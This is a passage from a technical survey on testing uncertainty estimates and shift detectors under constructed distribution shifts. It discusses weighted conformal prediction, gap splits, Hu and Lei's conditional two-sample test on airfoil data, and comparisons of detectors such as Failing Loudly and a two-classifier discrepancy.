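The methods in the last two rows widen their prediction sets in different places. The original model gives positive responses a low density, so the weighted method has to lower its density threshold to cover more of them. The lower threshold also applies to negative responses, so the set also grows around values that have become rarer. Choi's alternative tilts the model's predictive distribution toward positive responses before calibrating. Its sets are 30 percent shorter on average at nearly the same coverage, so a test that measured only coverage would miss the improvement.

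Neither method had access to the new responses, so Choi estimated a and b by finding the tilt whose implied input distribution best matched the new inputs. This works because a rise in positive responses also makes the values of v associated with them more common. When Choi weakened the link between v and the sign to a quarter of its original strength, coverage fell to 81.9 percent with joint weights alone and to 73.0 percent with joint weights and adjusted predictions. With no link, it fell to 72.7 and 49.3 percent, respectively. With the true weights, coverage stayed close to 90 percent for both methods throughout.

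At a quarter strength, the inputs still contained enough information for better weights. A simpler estimator that fitted the input shift and then the share of positive responses gave 90.4 percent with joint weights. It also failed when there was no link, because no estimator can succeed in that case.

Success also depends on assuming the right family of shifts. Suppose the tilt could include a term c·v·sign(y). Choi proves that the coefficients (a, b, c) = (1, 1.2, 0) and (1, 0.8, −3) then produce exactly the same distribution of inputs but different changes in the response, so even a perfect match to the new inputs could not show which shift had occurred. Choi's simulations exclude this term, so their good results are for a favorable case.

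Ai and Ren reweight for the inputs and then, instead of estimating the change in P(Y | X), raise the coverage level enough to allow for the worst change within a chosen distance. One such distance is total variation, the largest change in the probability of any event. If P(Y | X) may move by up to 5 percentage points in total variation at each x, a 90 percent guarantee requires the 95 percent quantile of the weighted residuals. With an allowance of 10 points, it requires the 100 percent quantile, and the intervals are infinite. The right allowance can't be determined from new inputs alone, but a tester who constructed the shift can calculate it. The tester can then check whether the method keeps its coverage when the change is within the allowance, and how much the allowance widens the intervals when P(Y | X) has not changed.

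### Gaps in a feature

Reweighting can only simulate shifts within the range the reference data cover. To see how a method behaves outside that range, testers remove part of a feature's range from the training data. *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Li and colleagues, 2019) introduced the standard design, the gap split. It sorts the rows by one feature, holds out the middle third as test data and trains on the outer two thirds. A dataset with eight features gives eight such splits.

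A gap split divides the data on a feature and keeps that feature as a model input, so P(Y | X) is unchanged but the density ratio in the gap is infinite. Ordinary conformal prediction with absolute residuals gives intervals of the same width in the gap as elsewhere, while weighted conformal prediction with the true weights gives infinite intervals there. Bayesian neural networks and ensembles are supposed to do better than either because they keep many plausible models, and their uncertainty should grow where those models disagree.

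Foong and colleagues showed that one popular approximation fails to do this. Mean-field variational inference treats the uncertainties of a network's weights as independent of one another. In a network with one hidden layer, fixed input weights and independent output weights, the variance of the output at x is

Var(output at x) = Σ Var(W_i) · φ(a_i(x))² + constant

Here W_i is the output weight of hidden unit i, a_i(x) is the unit's input (a linear function of x), and φ is the ReLU function, which is zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged. The square of φ is convex, and so is a sum of such squares, which means the sum is never higher between two points than at the higher of the two. The network's uncertainty therefore can't be low on both sides of a gap and high inside it. In a one-dimensional simulation, the same was true of a network whose input weights were also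 uncertain.

On real data, the methods were scored by the log-likelihood of the held-out responses, which penalizes confident errors heavily. Mean-field inference was among the best methods on ordinary random splits but failed badly on the gap splits of two datasets, energy and naval. A plain network with a single best setting of its weights also failed on those gap splits, scoring dozens or hundreds of log units below the best method, the linearized Laplace approximation. This older technique treats the network as linear in its weights around the best fit and keeps the correlations between the weights. It was the only method that did well on random splits without failing badly on any gap split.

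On three other datasets (power, protein and wine), the plain network was about as good as the Bayesian methods even in the gap. A gap in the inputs need not make prediction harder, and if the feature does not help to predict the response, a model's uncertainty need not rise there. *Uncertainty-Aware (UNA) Bases for Deep Bayesian Regression Using Multi-Headed Auxiliary Networks* (2020) therefore uses only features that are highly correlated with the response, such as the amount of cement in data on the strength of concrete. Correlation is only a rough guide, though, because a feature with a U-shaped effect can matter a great deal for prediction and still have zero correlation with the response.

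Researchers still use gap splits. In *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) needed uncertainty estimates that would lead a learning agent to unfamiliar situations. They compared methods on ten gap splits of each of eight standard datasets. The baseline was an ensemble of ten networks, each trained on a differently weighted version of the data. Their alternative adds a fixed random function to a trainable network, which learns to cancel that function on the training inputs. The part that remains uncancelled on other inputs is the uncertainty estimate. For the fixed function, they tried random ReLU networks and random Fourier functions, which are sums of cosine waves.

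| Method | Chance of ranking a badly predicted gap point above an ordinary point | Correlation of uncertainty with error |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 73% | 0.30 |
| Random ReLU networks | 75% | 0.18 |
| Random Fourier functions | 84% | 0.18 |

The difference has a similar cause to the one Foong and colleagues found. In the one-dimensional simulation of Diaz-Bone and colleagues, random ReLU networks were almost straight lines, so canceling them on both sides of a gap nearly canceled them in the middle. Fourier functions vary quickly enough that they don't fully cancel there.

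The ensemble's uncertainty correlated more strongly with the size of the errors than the random functions' uncertainty did. This is likely because the random functions never use the responses, so their uncertainty reflects distance from the training inputs rather than how hard the response is to predict. The noise-free response is unknown, so Diaz-Bone and colleagues measured error against a network trained on the full dataset, which makes the correlations approximate.

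The ranking score barely penalizes unnecessary uncertainty, because it compares ordinary points only with gap points whose error exceeds the 90th percentile of ordinary errors. A method can give every gap point high uncertainty, including those the model predicts well, without lowering its score. On the power data, the Fourier method scored 91 percent and the ensemble 56 percent, but neither method's uncertainty correlated appreciably with the error. This result and the earlier finding that a plain network copes well with gaps in these data suggest that much of the extra uncertainty there was unnecessary.

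Scores based on the density of the training data have a similar weakness. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) examines a score that correlates a model's uncertainty with the sparsity of the training inputs. A network with sigmoid activations received a lower score even though its uncertainty was more realistic.

A gap in the middle of the data tests interpolation, but a method may behave differently beyond the edge of the data. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) tests this by holding out the lowest or highest values of two features. It also ranks the test cases by uncertainty and tracks how accuracy changes as less certain cases are added. If the uncertainty is informative, accuracy should fall steadily. This is a more direct check of whether uncertainty is larger where predictions are less accurate than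 testing whether a method recognizes the held-out region.

### Undercoverage, needless widening and infinite intervals

**Undercoverage** has several possible causes, and a constructed shift lets the tester separate them. Repeating the experiment with new splits shows whether the shortfall is larger than chance would explain. The tester can then replace the estimated weights with the true ones, which are known up to a constant. If coverage recovers, errors in the estimated weights caused the shortfall. In one of Choi's classification tests, adjusting the predictions with estimated weights gave 81.4 percent coverage, while true weights gave 90.3 percent. If coverage stays low over many splits even with true input weights, P(Y | X) has probably changed. This can happen when the tester drops a feature that the weights depend on.

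The loss of coverage depends on where the weights are wrong as well as on the size of the error. If P(Y | X) is unchanged, Ai and Ren's theorem limits the average loss to half the mean absolute difference between the estimated and true density ratios, when both have an average of 1 over the reference data. Choi uses the same kind of limit for joint ratios. In one test with a misspecified shift, the limit guaranteed only 52 percent coverage, but the weighted method achieved 87.5 percent. Wrong weights do little harm in regions where the intervals almost always contain the response, and the most harm when they are too low for cases that the intervals tend to miss.

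**Needless widening** goes unnoticed if the tester checks only for coverage below the target. One good control is to tilt on a covariate unrelated to the size of the model's errors. Ordinary intervals then keep their coverage without correction, so a method whose intervals become much wider is reacting to a harmless shift. A small increase in width is legitimate if the method is allowing for a smaller effective sample.

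Average interval width has to be read together with coverage in parts of the data. *TabReliBench* (2026), a benchmark of large pretrained models for tables, reports coverage both overall and in the worst slab, the slice of covariate space where coverage is lowest. Combining more predictions from each model sometimes moved overall coverage closer to 90 percent only by widening the intervals, and coverage in the worst slab did not always improve as well.

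**Infinite intervals** always cover the true response, so they can make a failing method look successful. With a 90 percent target, weighted conformal prediction gives an infinite interval whenever the new point's weight exceeds one ninth of the total calibration weight. In the chord-length split with 5 percent of the rows flipped, long chords have a density ratio of 17.9. A calibration sample of 100 reference rows has a total weight of about 100, and one ninth of that is 11, so every long-chord case, 89 percent of the new group, gets an infinite interval. Finite intervals for these cases require a calibration sample of about 160 rows or more.

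The median interval length stays finite as long as fewer than half of the intervals are infinite, so the tester should report the share of infinite intervals, along with coverage and length among the finite ones. Capping the estimated weights makes the intervals finite but changes the distribution for which the guarantee holds.

Tilts on the response can produce infinite sets in another way. Under the tilt exp(βy), a candidate response's weight depends on its value and grows without limit in one direction. Beyond some value, every candidate's weight exceeds the one-ninth threshold, so the candidate enters the set however implausible it is under the model. Choi's tilt on the sign of y avoids this growth because the weight takes only two values at each input. A program that checks candidates only on a finite grid would report a finite length for an infinite set.

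An infinite interval is sometimes correct. Where the reference data contain no comparable cases, they cannot limit the response without an assumption about how it varies with the inputs. Bayesian networks and ensembles give finite intervals in a gap because they rely on such assumptions, and a gap split tests whether those assumptions suit the data.

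## Testing for a changed relation between inputs and response

Weighted conformal prediction corrects for a covariate shift only if P(Y | X) has not changed. Hu and Lei used the same weights to test that assumption. They released the test as a preprint in 2020, and the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* published a later version, Hu and Lei (2024), *A Two-Sample Conditional Distribution Test Using Conformal Prediction and Weighted Rank Sum*. The airfoil results and Hu and Lei's simulations below come from the preprint.

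### How the test works

The test gives every point a score, the ratio of the two conditional densities:

V(x, y) = p_ref(y | x) / p_new(y | x)

A low score means the response y is more typical of the new data than of the reference data at the same x. If P(Y | X) has changed, new points should tend to score lower than comparable reference points. The procedure checks this as follows.

1. Set aside K new points for ranking, along with K separate batches of m reference points each. Keep the remaining rows for fitting.
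2. On the fitting rows, train one classifier on X and another on X and Y. Together they give estimates of the density ratio r(x) and the score V(x, y).
3. Pair each of the K new points with its own batch, and give each of the m + 1 points a share of the weight in proportion to r(x).
4. Compute the new point's rank U. This is the total share of the batch points that score lower, plus a random fraction of the new point's own share.
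5. Average the K ranks, and reject the null hypothesis if the average is far enough below 1/2.

For example, suppose a batch has four reference points with density ratios of 1, 1, 2 and 4, and the new point has a ratio of 2. The five ratios sum to 10. If the first and third reference points score lower than the new point, they contribute 3/10. The new point contributes 2/10, so U falls at random between 0.3 and 0.5.

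If P(Y | X) is unchanged and the weights are correct, U is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The average of K ranks then has mean 1/2 and variance 1/(12K), so a test at the 5 percent level rejects when the average is below 1/2 − 1.645/√(12K). With 64 ranks, the threshold is 0.441.

To see why a change lowers the ranks, suppose P(X) is the same in both samples. Points with a score of 2 are then twice as common in the reference data as in the new data, and points with a score of 0.5 are half as common. High scores are therefore more common among the reference points, so a new point ranks below the middle on average. The weights extend this argument to samples with different P(X).

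In the two-by-two example, tripling the weight of Y = 1 raised P(Y = 1 | X = 0) from 0.20 to 0.43 and P(Y = 1 | X = 1) from 0.80 to 0.92. The scores for Y = 1 are therefore 0.47 at X = 0 and 0.87 at X = 1, and the scores for Y = 0 are 1.4 and 2.6. With exact ratios and large batches, the average rank falls to about 0.40, and a test with 64 ranks would reject about 90 percent of the time. Reweighting X alone to reach the same P(X = 1) would leave the average rank at 0.50.

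### What validity and power require

The false alarm rate depends on the density ratio r(x) but not on the score. If the weights are right, any score function, even one from a useless classifier, gives uniform ranks under the null hypothesis. Unless the user knows that P(X) is the same in both samples, Hu and Lei's theorem requires the error in r(x) to shrink faster than 1/√K.

This condition is strict because averaging more ranks makes the test more sensitive to bias as well as to real changes. Suppose poor weights lower the average rank by 0.02. With 38 ranks, which Hu and Lei used for 200 new points, the false alarm rate rises from 5 to about 11 percent. With 588 ranks, which they used for 5,000 new points, it rises to about 51 percent.

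Power also requires a good estimate of the score and large enough batches. In the simulation with a raised intercept and 200 new points, power was 32 percent with batches of five, 48 percent with batches of ten and 75 percent with batches of 50. The covariate shift in that simulation was large, two standard deviations, so a typical new point had a density ratio of about 7, while the ratios of five reference points add up to about 5 on average. The part of a new point's rank that comes from its own weight is a random number. The new point often held more than half of the total weight in a batch of five, but closer to an eighth in a batch of 50.

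Hu and Lei simulated four models in which P(Y | X) had not changed. With 5,000 new points and weights from random forests, the test raised false alarms in 63 to 100 percent of runs, depending on the model and the batch size. In the linear model, the range was 78 to 100 percent. That rate fell to between 4 and 6 percent when they kept the random forest's scores but used the true weights, so the errors in the weights caused the false alarms.

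As the number of new points rose from 200 to 5,000, the average total error in a batch's shares, with batches of ten, fell only from 0.53 to 0.35. Meanwhile, the factor √(12K), which multiplies any bias in the average rank, rose from 21 to 84. The error of logistic regression fell from 0.17 to 0.03.

**A test can have a correct false alarm rate but almost no power.** In another of the four models, the new covariates had the same means as the reference covariates but twice the variance. Logistic regression with only linear terms can't fit the resulting density ratio, and it estimated a ratio of about 1 everywhere. The scores were therefore also about 1, their ranks were essentially random, and the false alarm rate was close to 5 percent. But when the variance of the noise also doubled, which changes P(Y | X), the test rejected in only 6 to 7 percent of runs with 5,000 new points. With quadratic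 terms, it rejected in all of them. Runs in which P(Y | X) stayed the same would not have revealed this problem with the linear version.

The neural network needed more data in this model. It raised false alarms in 18 to 26 percent of runs with 200 new points, but in only 3 to 4 percent with 500.

In deployment nobody knows the true weights, so Hu and Lei suggest checking how often the classifier trained on X misclassifies held-out rows, and being cautious when this error is high. But the error is also high when P(X) has not changed, so a high error is a warning mainly when another classifier does much better on the same rows.

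### The random and tilted airfoil partitions

Hu and Lei applied the test to five partitions of the airfoil data. The null hypothesis is true for the random partition and the covariate tilt. The table gives the share of 1,000 runs in which the test rejected the null hypothesis at the 5 percent level.

| Partition | Batch size | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | 5.4% | 4.0% |
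| Random | 5 | 5.6% | 4.6% |
| Random | 10 | 3.8% | 5.4% |
| Tilted | 2 | 4.8% | 5.9% |
| Tilted | 5 | 6.9% | 7.4% |
| Tilted | 10 | 6.7% | 6.8% |

The standard error of these rates is about 0.7 percentage points. All six results for the random partition lie within two standard errors of 5 percent. For the tilt, the four results with batches of five and ten lie 2.5 to 3.5 standard errors above 5 percent. Hu and Lei describe the rates as close to the nominal level, which is fair for practical purposes, but the excess is unlikely to be due to chance. The test probably raises false alarms about 7 percent of the time on this tilt with these batch sizes.

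Errors in the weights are one possible cause. The tilt is linear, so logistic regression has the right form, but with batches of ten, only 181 reference rows and 184 new rows remained to fit it.

Duplicate rows are another possible cause of the alarms. Hu and Lei drew the 226 tilted points with replacement from a pool of 902 rows, then divided them between fitting and ranking. Each ranked point therefore had an average of at least 0.2 copies among the fitting rows, and more if the weights were very uneven. A classifier fitted to a copy of a row marked "new" will tend to give that row a low score, which lowers its rank and makes an alarm more likely. We can't separate these causes using the published rates, but rerunning the test with shuffled weights could show the effect of the duplicates.

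### The chord, velocity and response splits

The other three partitions can't give a rejection rate, because the data almost completely determine the groups. Hu and Lei still ran the test 1,000 times on each, because the result also depends on which rows are used for fitting and on the random fractions in the ranks. They reported the median p-value and the average error of the classifier that predicts the group from X.

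| Split | Batch size | Median p, logistic | Median p, network | Error, logistic | Error, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chord | 2 | 0.269 | 0.506 | 19.5% | 7.1% |
| Chord | 5 | 0.167 | 0.472 | 15.1% | 6.1% |
| Chord | 10 | 0.087 | 0.487 | 28.7% | 6.4% |
| Velocity | 2 | 0.003 | 0.495 | 33.3% | 9.1% |
| Velocity | 5 | 0.000 | 0.413 | 19.8% | 8.1% |
| Velocity | 10 | 0.000 | 0.293 | 74.4% | 17.1% |
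| Response | 2 | 0.000 | 0.009 | 32.9% | 15.5% |
| Response | 5 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 23.4% | 12.7% |
| Response | 10 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 37.1% | 19.6% |

The median of many p-values from one dataset is not a valid p-value, so Hu and Lei double it and cap the result at 1, following DiCiccio, DiCiccio and Romano. Under the null hypothesis, each p-value has at most a 5 percent chance of being 0.05 or less, so on average at most 5 percent of them are that small. For the median to be 0.05 or less, at least half of them must be. By Markov's inequality, the chance of this is at most 0.05/0.5, or 10 percent. Doubling the median lowers this bound to 5 percent, however strongly the p-values depend on one another.

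The table shows the medians before doubling. Doubling raises the network's median for the response split from 0.009 to 0.018 and the logistic regression's median for the chord split from 0.087 to 0.174. It doesn't change which results are significant at the 5 percent level.

On the response split, both classifiers lead to rejection at every batch size, which is correct by construction. This is the only one of the five partitions on which Hu and Lei could show that the test detects a change in real data. The change is drastic, because the two groups have no responses in common apart from the flipped rows. The result therefore gives little evidence of whether the test detects smaller changes.

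When the data are split on chord length, the p-values are large, and Hu and Lei conclude that there is no strong evidence that P(Y | X) changed. The null hypothesis seems to hold almost by construction here, because the deleted chord length can be predicted almost exactly from the other covariates.

This inference is not Hu and Lei's own, but a calculation from the published figures for each batch size supports it. The rows set aside for ranking contain m reference rows for each new one. If Hu and Lei measured the error on those rows, the flips alone would cause errors of 7.1 percent for batches of two, 6.0 percent for batches of five and 5.5 percent for batches of ten. The network's errors of 7.1, 6.1 and 6.4 percent are almost the same for the first two sizes and slightly higher for the third, perhaps because batches of ten left the fewest rows for fitting.

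Raising no alarm is therefore correct, but the test would have had difficulty raising one anyway, because most new rows have long chords and therefore a density ratio of about 18. A batch of ten reference rows has a 60 percent chance of containing no long chords. In that case, a new point with a long chord holds 94 percent of the weight, and its rank is almost purely random. Averaged over all possible batches, the reference rows hold only about a quarter of the weight in batches of ten when the new point has a long chord, and 6 percent in batches of two.

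The network produced a median p-value of about 0.5, as random ranks would. This result is as inconclusive as a low value of Oda's measure for inputs that nearly identify the group. A tester could check the test's power by adding a fixed number of decibels to every response in the new group and rerunning the test. If the test still detects no change at, say, 3 decibels, the original p-values are not evidence of stability.

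On the velocity split, the test's result depends on the classifier. Logistic regression gives p-values of 0.003 or less, while the network gives 0.293 to 0.495. Hu and Lei trust the network more because it has the lower classification error, and the test's validity depends on the density ratio that the classifier provides.

The error rates support the paper's claim that logistic regression is weak here. On ranking rows, always answering "reference" would be wrong 33 percent of the time with batches of two and 17 percent with batches of five. Logistic regression was wrong 33 and 20 percent of the time, so it did no better than that rule. With batches of ten its error was 74 percent, which is worse than chance, probably because the fitting and ranking rows had different proportions of new and reference rows. The fitting rows contained 389 new rows and 278 reference rows, while the ranking rows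 contained ten reference rows for each new one. A classifier that leans toward "new" would therefore misclassify most ranking rows.

But P(Y | X) may still have changed. At every batch size, the network's errors exceed what the flips explain, so the remaining covariates may not fully determine the deleted velocity. Deleting it could then have changed P(Y | X) slightly, and the logistic regression's alarm would be correct, even though something other than that change triggered it.

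The network's p-value also falls from 0.495 to 0.293 as the batches grow. A small real change would produce this pattern, because larger batches give the test more power. But larger batches also leave fewer rows for fitting, and errors in the weights could produce the same pattern. High-velocity rows have a density ratio of about 18 too, so the test has as little power here as in the chord split.

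This split has no known correct verdict, so a tester should not count either result as a success or a failure. A tester can learn more by keeping the split but replacing every response with one simulated from a model of the other four covariates. P(Y | X) is then the same in both groups by design. If the test still rejects with weights from logistic regression, those weights are producing false alarms on this split.

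### Why every such test needs assumptions

Hu and Lei's reliance on an accurate density ratio is a special case of a general limit. In *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing*, Lee, Cha and Kim (2024) proved that when the covariates are continuous, no test can work without assumptions about the distributions. If a test keeps its false alarm rate at or below 5 percent for every pair of distributions with the same P(Y | X), its power against every alternative is at most 5 percent, no better than rejecting at random. This limit doesn't apply to comparing P(X) or P(X, Y), where permutation tests control false alarms and still have power.

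Two samples rarely contain exactly the same x, so a test has to compare responses at nearby points. Suppose the response depends on the tenth decimal place of some covariate in the same way in both samples, but the samples differ in how often each digit occurs there. This is a pure covariate shift, but in any realistic dataset it would look exactly like a change in P(Y | X). To have any power, a test must rule out such cases, for instance by assuming that the distributions are smooth or that the density ratio can be estimated accurately.

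A constructed covariate shift can show that a test's assumptions hold for one kind of shift, but not that the test is valid in general, however many such shifts are tried.

### Later tests

Lee and colleagues describe two general ways to build a conditional test. One reweights one sample by the density ratio of the inputs X, then compares the joint distributions of X and the response Y with any ordinary two-sample method, such as a classifier or maximum mean discrepancy. This requires only that density ratio. Hu and Lei's test takes the same approach, but its score also requires the ratio of the conditional densities.

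The other way is to treat the group as a third variable and test whether the response is independent of the group once X is known. One of the many tests of conditional independence is the generalized covariance measure, which doesn't need a density ratio. It predicts both the response and the group from X and checks whether the two sets of prediction errors are correlated.

These tests assume that each row's group is random, but in a two-sample problem the group sizes are fixed. Lee and colleagues solve this by drawing random group sizes and discarding the leftover rows. With 2,000 rows in each group, their procedure keeps 3,785 of the 4,000. In one simulation, this step lowered the false alarm rate of a kernel-based independence test from 50 percent to 5 percent. But it raised the rate of another test, which compares the accuracy of random forests, to between 25 and 28 percent.

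In *De-Biased Two-Sample U-Statistics with Application to Conditional Distribution Testing*, Chen and Lei (2025) revised Hu and Lei's test to make it less sensitive to estimation error. They added a correction that removes the leading bias and rotated which part of the data is used for fitting. They found that errors in some of the estimated quantities don't affect the false alarm rate, but errors in the others must still shrink at the usual rate, so the corrected test needs good estimates of those.

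Lee and colleagues compared these tests in simulations with ten covariates and 500 runs per setting. One setting follows Hu and Lei's linear model, with the intercept raised by 0.5 and heavier-tailed noise. In one version of this setting, the covariates shift by two standard deviations. In the other, both samples are cut off at ±0.5 in every covariate, which keeps the density ratio bounded. The table shows power at the largest sample size, 2,000. These six tests had false alarm rates between 2 and 8 percent.

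| Test | Power, large covariate shift | Power, bounded density ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and Lei | 69% | 100% |
| Chen and Lei | 67% | 99% |
| Weighted classifier | 9% | 99% |
| Weighted maximum mean discrepancy | 9% | 100% |
| Generalized covariance measure | 70% | 93% |
| Conditional maximum mean discrepancy | 49% | 100% |

Under the large covariate shift, the two weighted tests that compare joint distributions lost nearly all their power. The effective share of the rows is only 2 percent under this shift, so little of the reweighted sample contributes. Hu and Lei's test kept most of its power, possibly because the ranks limit the influence of any single heavily weighted point. The bias correction gave no advantage here, and with a sample size of 200 and a bounded ratio it reduced power from 56 to 33 percent.

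Hu and Lei's test did much worse when the spread of the response changed. In a second setting, the standard deviation of the noise fell from 10 to between 4 and 5, and one of ten coefficients dropped to zero. The test rejected in only 3 to 8 percent of runs at every sample size, even with a bounded density ratio. Maximum mean discrepancy rejected in all runs at a sample size of 2,000. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to the conditional density ratio being hard to estimate when responses vary widely.

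A simpler explanation is that they estimated the ratios with linear logistic regression, which can't represent a change in variance. Hu and Lei had the same problem in their own simulation, where the noise variance fell to a quarter. Linear logistic regression almost never detected the change, but adding quadratic terms gave a power of 100 percent with 5,000 new points. The result in the second setting may therefore reflect the choice of classifier more than the test. The generalized covariance measure also failed in this setting when the density ratio was unbounded, rejecting in 4 to 6 percent of runs, because it tests for differences in the mean response.

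The tests also differ in how much data they need for estimating the density ratio. When Lee and colleagues used 20 percent of the data to estimate a bounded ratio in the linear setting, the maximum mean discrepancy test raised false alarms in 65 to 81 percent of runs. With 80 percent of the data, the rate fell to between 6 and 9 percent. The false alarm rate of Hu and Lei's test was between 4 and 7 percent in both cases.

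### Constructed shifts in other real data

Lee and colleagues built shifts from two larger datasets instead of using the airfoil partitions. One has the prices of about 53,000 diamonds and six covariates, and the other has the critical temperatures of 21,263 superconductors and 81 covariates. For the covariates of the new sample, they drew rows with weights exp(−x₁²), where x₁ is the standardized first covariate. This tilt is nonlinear, so linear logistic regression does not have its usual advantage.

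They drew the responses separately from the covariates, uniformly from the whole dataset for both samples in the null case, and with weights exp(−y) for the new sample in the alternative. This guarantees that the correct verdict is known, but it also destroys the relation between price and size in the diamonds, and between composition and temperature in the superconductors. The airfoil tilt is more demanding in this respect because it keeps each response with its own covariates. When the response depends on X, errors in the weights can make an unchanged relation look different, whereas a response unrelated to X has the same distribution under any weights.

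Even so, with linear logistic regression, several density-ratio tests, especially the classifier-based ones, raised too many false alarms on the superconductor data. Kernel logistic regression, which is more flexible, reduced the false-alarm rates considerably. On the diamond data, most of the tests had rates close to 5 percent with either method. At a sample size of 2,000, the kernel version took up to 40 seconds per test, while the linear version took less than a second. The two kernel tests that avoid density ratios took more than five minutes.

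On the superconductor data, the independence tests and the kernel tests had smaller errors in their false alarm rates than the density-ratio tests did. The exception was the generalized covariance measure, whose false alarm rate rose as the sample grew. No test was best throughout, and Lee and colleagues decline to recommend one for each type of data.

In *Conditional Testing Based on Localized Conformal p-Values*, Wu et al. (2025) compute conformal p-values by comparing each response mainly with those at nearby covariate values. They then combine the p-values into a weighted statistic for comparing two samples.

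### Testing for harm in a subgroup

All these tests share the null hypothesis that P(Y | X) has not changed at all. With enough data, they will reject it for changes too small to matter. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, test a different null, that a change in P(Y | X) has not raised a given model's loss by more than a tolerance τ in any subgroup above a minimum size. They split the change in average loss into two parts:

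R_new(f) − R_ref(f) = (E_new[Z_ref(X)] − E_ref[Z_ref(X)]) + E_new[Z_new(X) − Z_ref(X)]

Z_ref(x) is the model's expected loss at x under the reference P(Y | X), and Z_new(x) is its expected loss at x under the new P(Y | X). The first part comes from the change in inputs, and the second from the change in the relation between inputs and response. Singh and colleagues then look for a subgroup in which the second part exceeds τ.

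The overall error can hide such a subgroup. In the two-by-two example, the model that predicts Y = X has an error of 20 percent both before and after the tester triples the weight of Y = 1. But its error rises from 20 to 43 percent at X = 0 and falls from 20 to 8 percent at X = 1. These changes cancel because 35 percent of the new cases have X = 0. With a tolerance of 10 points and a minimum subgroup size of 20 percent, the subgroup test should still raise an alarm.

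## Comparing detectors on constructed shifts and simulated streams

Any detector can catch more shifts by raising more alarms, so a comparison means little unless all the detectors have the same false alarm rate. Published comparisons vary widely in how they handle this, and most test their authors' own method.

### A protocol

1. Work out the correct verdict for each pairing of detector and construction from the detector's null hypothesis.
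2. Run each detector on unshifted data and set its threshold to give the chosen false alarm rate. Then measure the rate again on unshifted data generated with different random seeds, and keep the threshold for every construction.
3. Run each construction at several strengths, starting from zero, and give all the detectors the same samples.
4. Record how often each detector raises an alarm, how long it takes and, if it names a kind of shift, how often the name is right.

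Separate seeds matter because a threshold chosen on a few runs fits those runs. Suppose a tester sets the threshold just above the highest value that a detector's statistic reached in ten unshifted runs. The false alarm rate on those ten runs is then zero. But an eleventh unshifted run is as likely as any other to have the highest value, so the detector will raise a false alarm on it with probability 1/11, or about 9 percent. With 99 calibration runs, the probability falls to 1 percent. Checking the rate also takes many runs, because zero false alarms in ten new runs is compatible with a true rate as high as 31 percent.

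If one detector tests every observation and another tests a daily batch, the tester should give them the same chance of a false alarm over the same stretch of data, not the same chance per test.

Average detection delays can also be misleading, because testers usually compute them only over the runs in which the detector raised an alarm. A detector that misses the hard cases therefore looks faster than it is. One remedy is to count a missed change as a delay equal to the length of the stream after the change.

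### An early benchmark

In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) followed much of this protocol. They shifted two datasets of small images, MNIST and CIFAR-10, by adding noise, rotating and moving the images, removing members of one class, or perturbing images to fool a classifier. Where it made sense, they used three intensities and altered 10, 50 or 100 percent of the images. They also included a case with no shift, and tested the detectors on between 10 and 10,000 new images.

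Most of the detectors first compress each image to a few numbers and then compare the two samples. The best detector overall applied a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to each class probability from an ordinary image classifier, with a correction for the number of tests. It detected 19 percent of the shifts with 10 images, 47 percent with 100 and 79 percent with 10,000. A classifier trained to tell old images from new ones detected only 21 percent with 100 images but 67 percent with 10,000, because it needs data for training as well as for testing.

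The strength of the shift mattered as much as the choice of detector. With 20 images, the best method found 54 percent of the large shifts and none of the small ones. Removing members of one class was hard to detect. The detection rate was 7 percent with 200 images and 70 percent with 10,000. Each rate is an average over only five random splits of the data, so small differences between methods are not reliable.

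Two of their tests used existing splits of the data. COIL-100 contains photographs of objects from all angles, and a standard split puts the views from one half of the rotation in the reference data and the views from the other half in the new data. The detectors found this shift easily, but it did not reduce the classifier's accuracy. The detectors also found a shift between the published training and test sets of MNIST, which many researchers treat as a random partition. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, and a test on the sixes alone gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰. A tester who needs an unshifted control should therefore shuffle the data rather than rely on a published split.

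### The two-classifier discrepancy

*Failing Loudly* asked only whether P(X) had changed. To find out whether P(Y | X) has changed as well, Oda, in *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators*, pools two datasets in equal numbers and trains two classifiers to tell which dataset each row came from. The first sees X, and the second sees X and Y. Let L₁ and L₂ be their average log losses on held-out rows. A classifier that always gives even odds has a loss of ln 2, about 0.693, so

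I = ln 2 − L₁

measures how much the inputs reveal about the source of a row, and

D = L₁ − L₂

measures how much the response adds.

D is zero under a covariate shift because of how the odds factor. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a row came from dataset A rather than B are

[p_A(x) / p_B(x)] · [p_A(y | x) / p_B(y | x)]

If P(Y | X) is the same in both datasets, the second factor is 1 everywhere. The best classifier given both X and Y then produces the same odds as the best classifier given only X, however much the distribution of X differs between the datasets.

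In the two-by-two example, tripling the weight of Y = 1 gives I = 0.012 and D = 0.022. Reweighting X alone to reach the same P(X = 1) also gives I = 0.012, but D = 0. These values are small compared with the maximum of ln 2 ≈ 0.693, even though tripling a weight is a substantial change. D is easiest to interpret when P(X) is unchanged and the inputs fully determine the label, because D divided by ln 2 is then the share of rows whose label differs between the datasets.

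D can't exceed ln 2 − I, because I + D equals ln 2 − L₂ and the log loss L₂ can't be negative. In the chord-length split of the airfoil data with 5 percent of the rows flipped, chord length alone gives I = 0.41, so D could not exceed 0.28 even if every response had changed.

Oda compared ten measures on 202 pairs of datasets built from simulated data, electricity prices and the Covertype forest data. Pairs from the two real sources had no shift, a covariate shift, a concept shift, or both kinds of shift. Oda made the covariate shifts by sampling rows unevenly along a principal component, and the concept shifts by rotating the class labels within one region. Oda also recorded how many labels each alteration changed.

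The score was the AUC, here the chance that a measure ranks a random concept-shift pair above a random covariate-shift pair.

| Measure | AUC |
|---|---|
| Two-classifier discrepancy | 1.0 |
| Nearest-neighbor estimate of the same quantity | 1.0 |
| Classifier with local permutations | 0.90 |
| Five measures based on models' predictions or errors | 0.78–0.82 |
| Two distances between input distributions | 0.0 |

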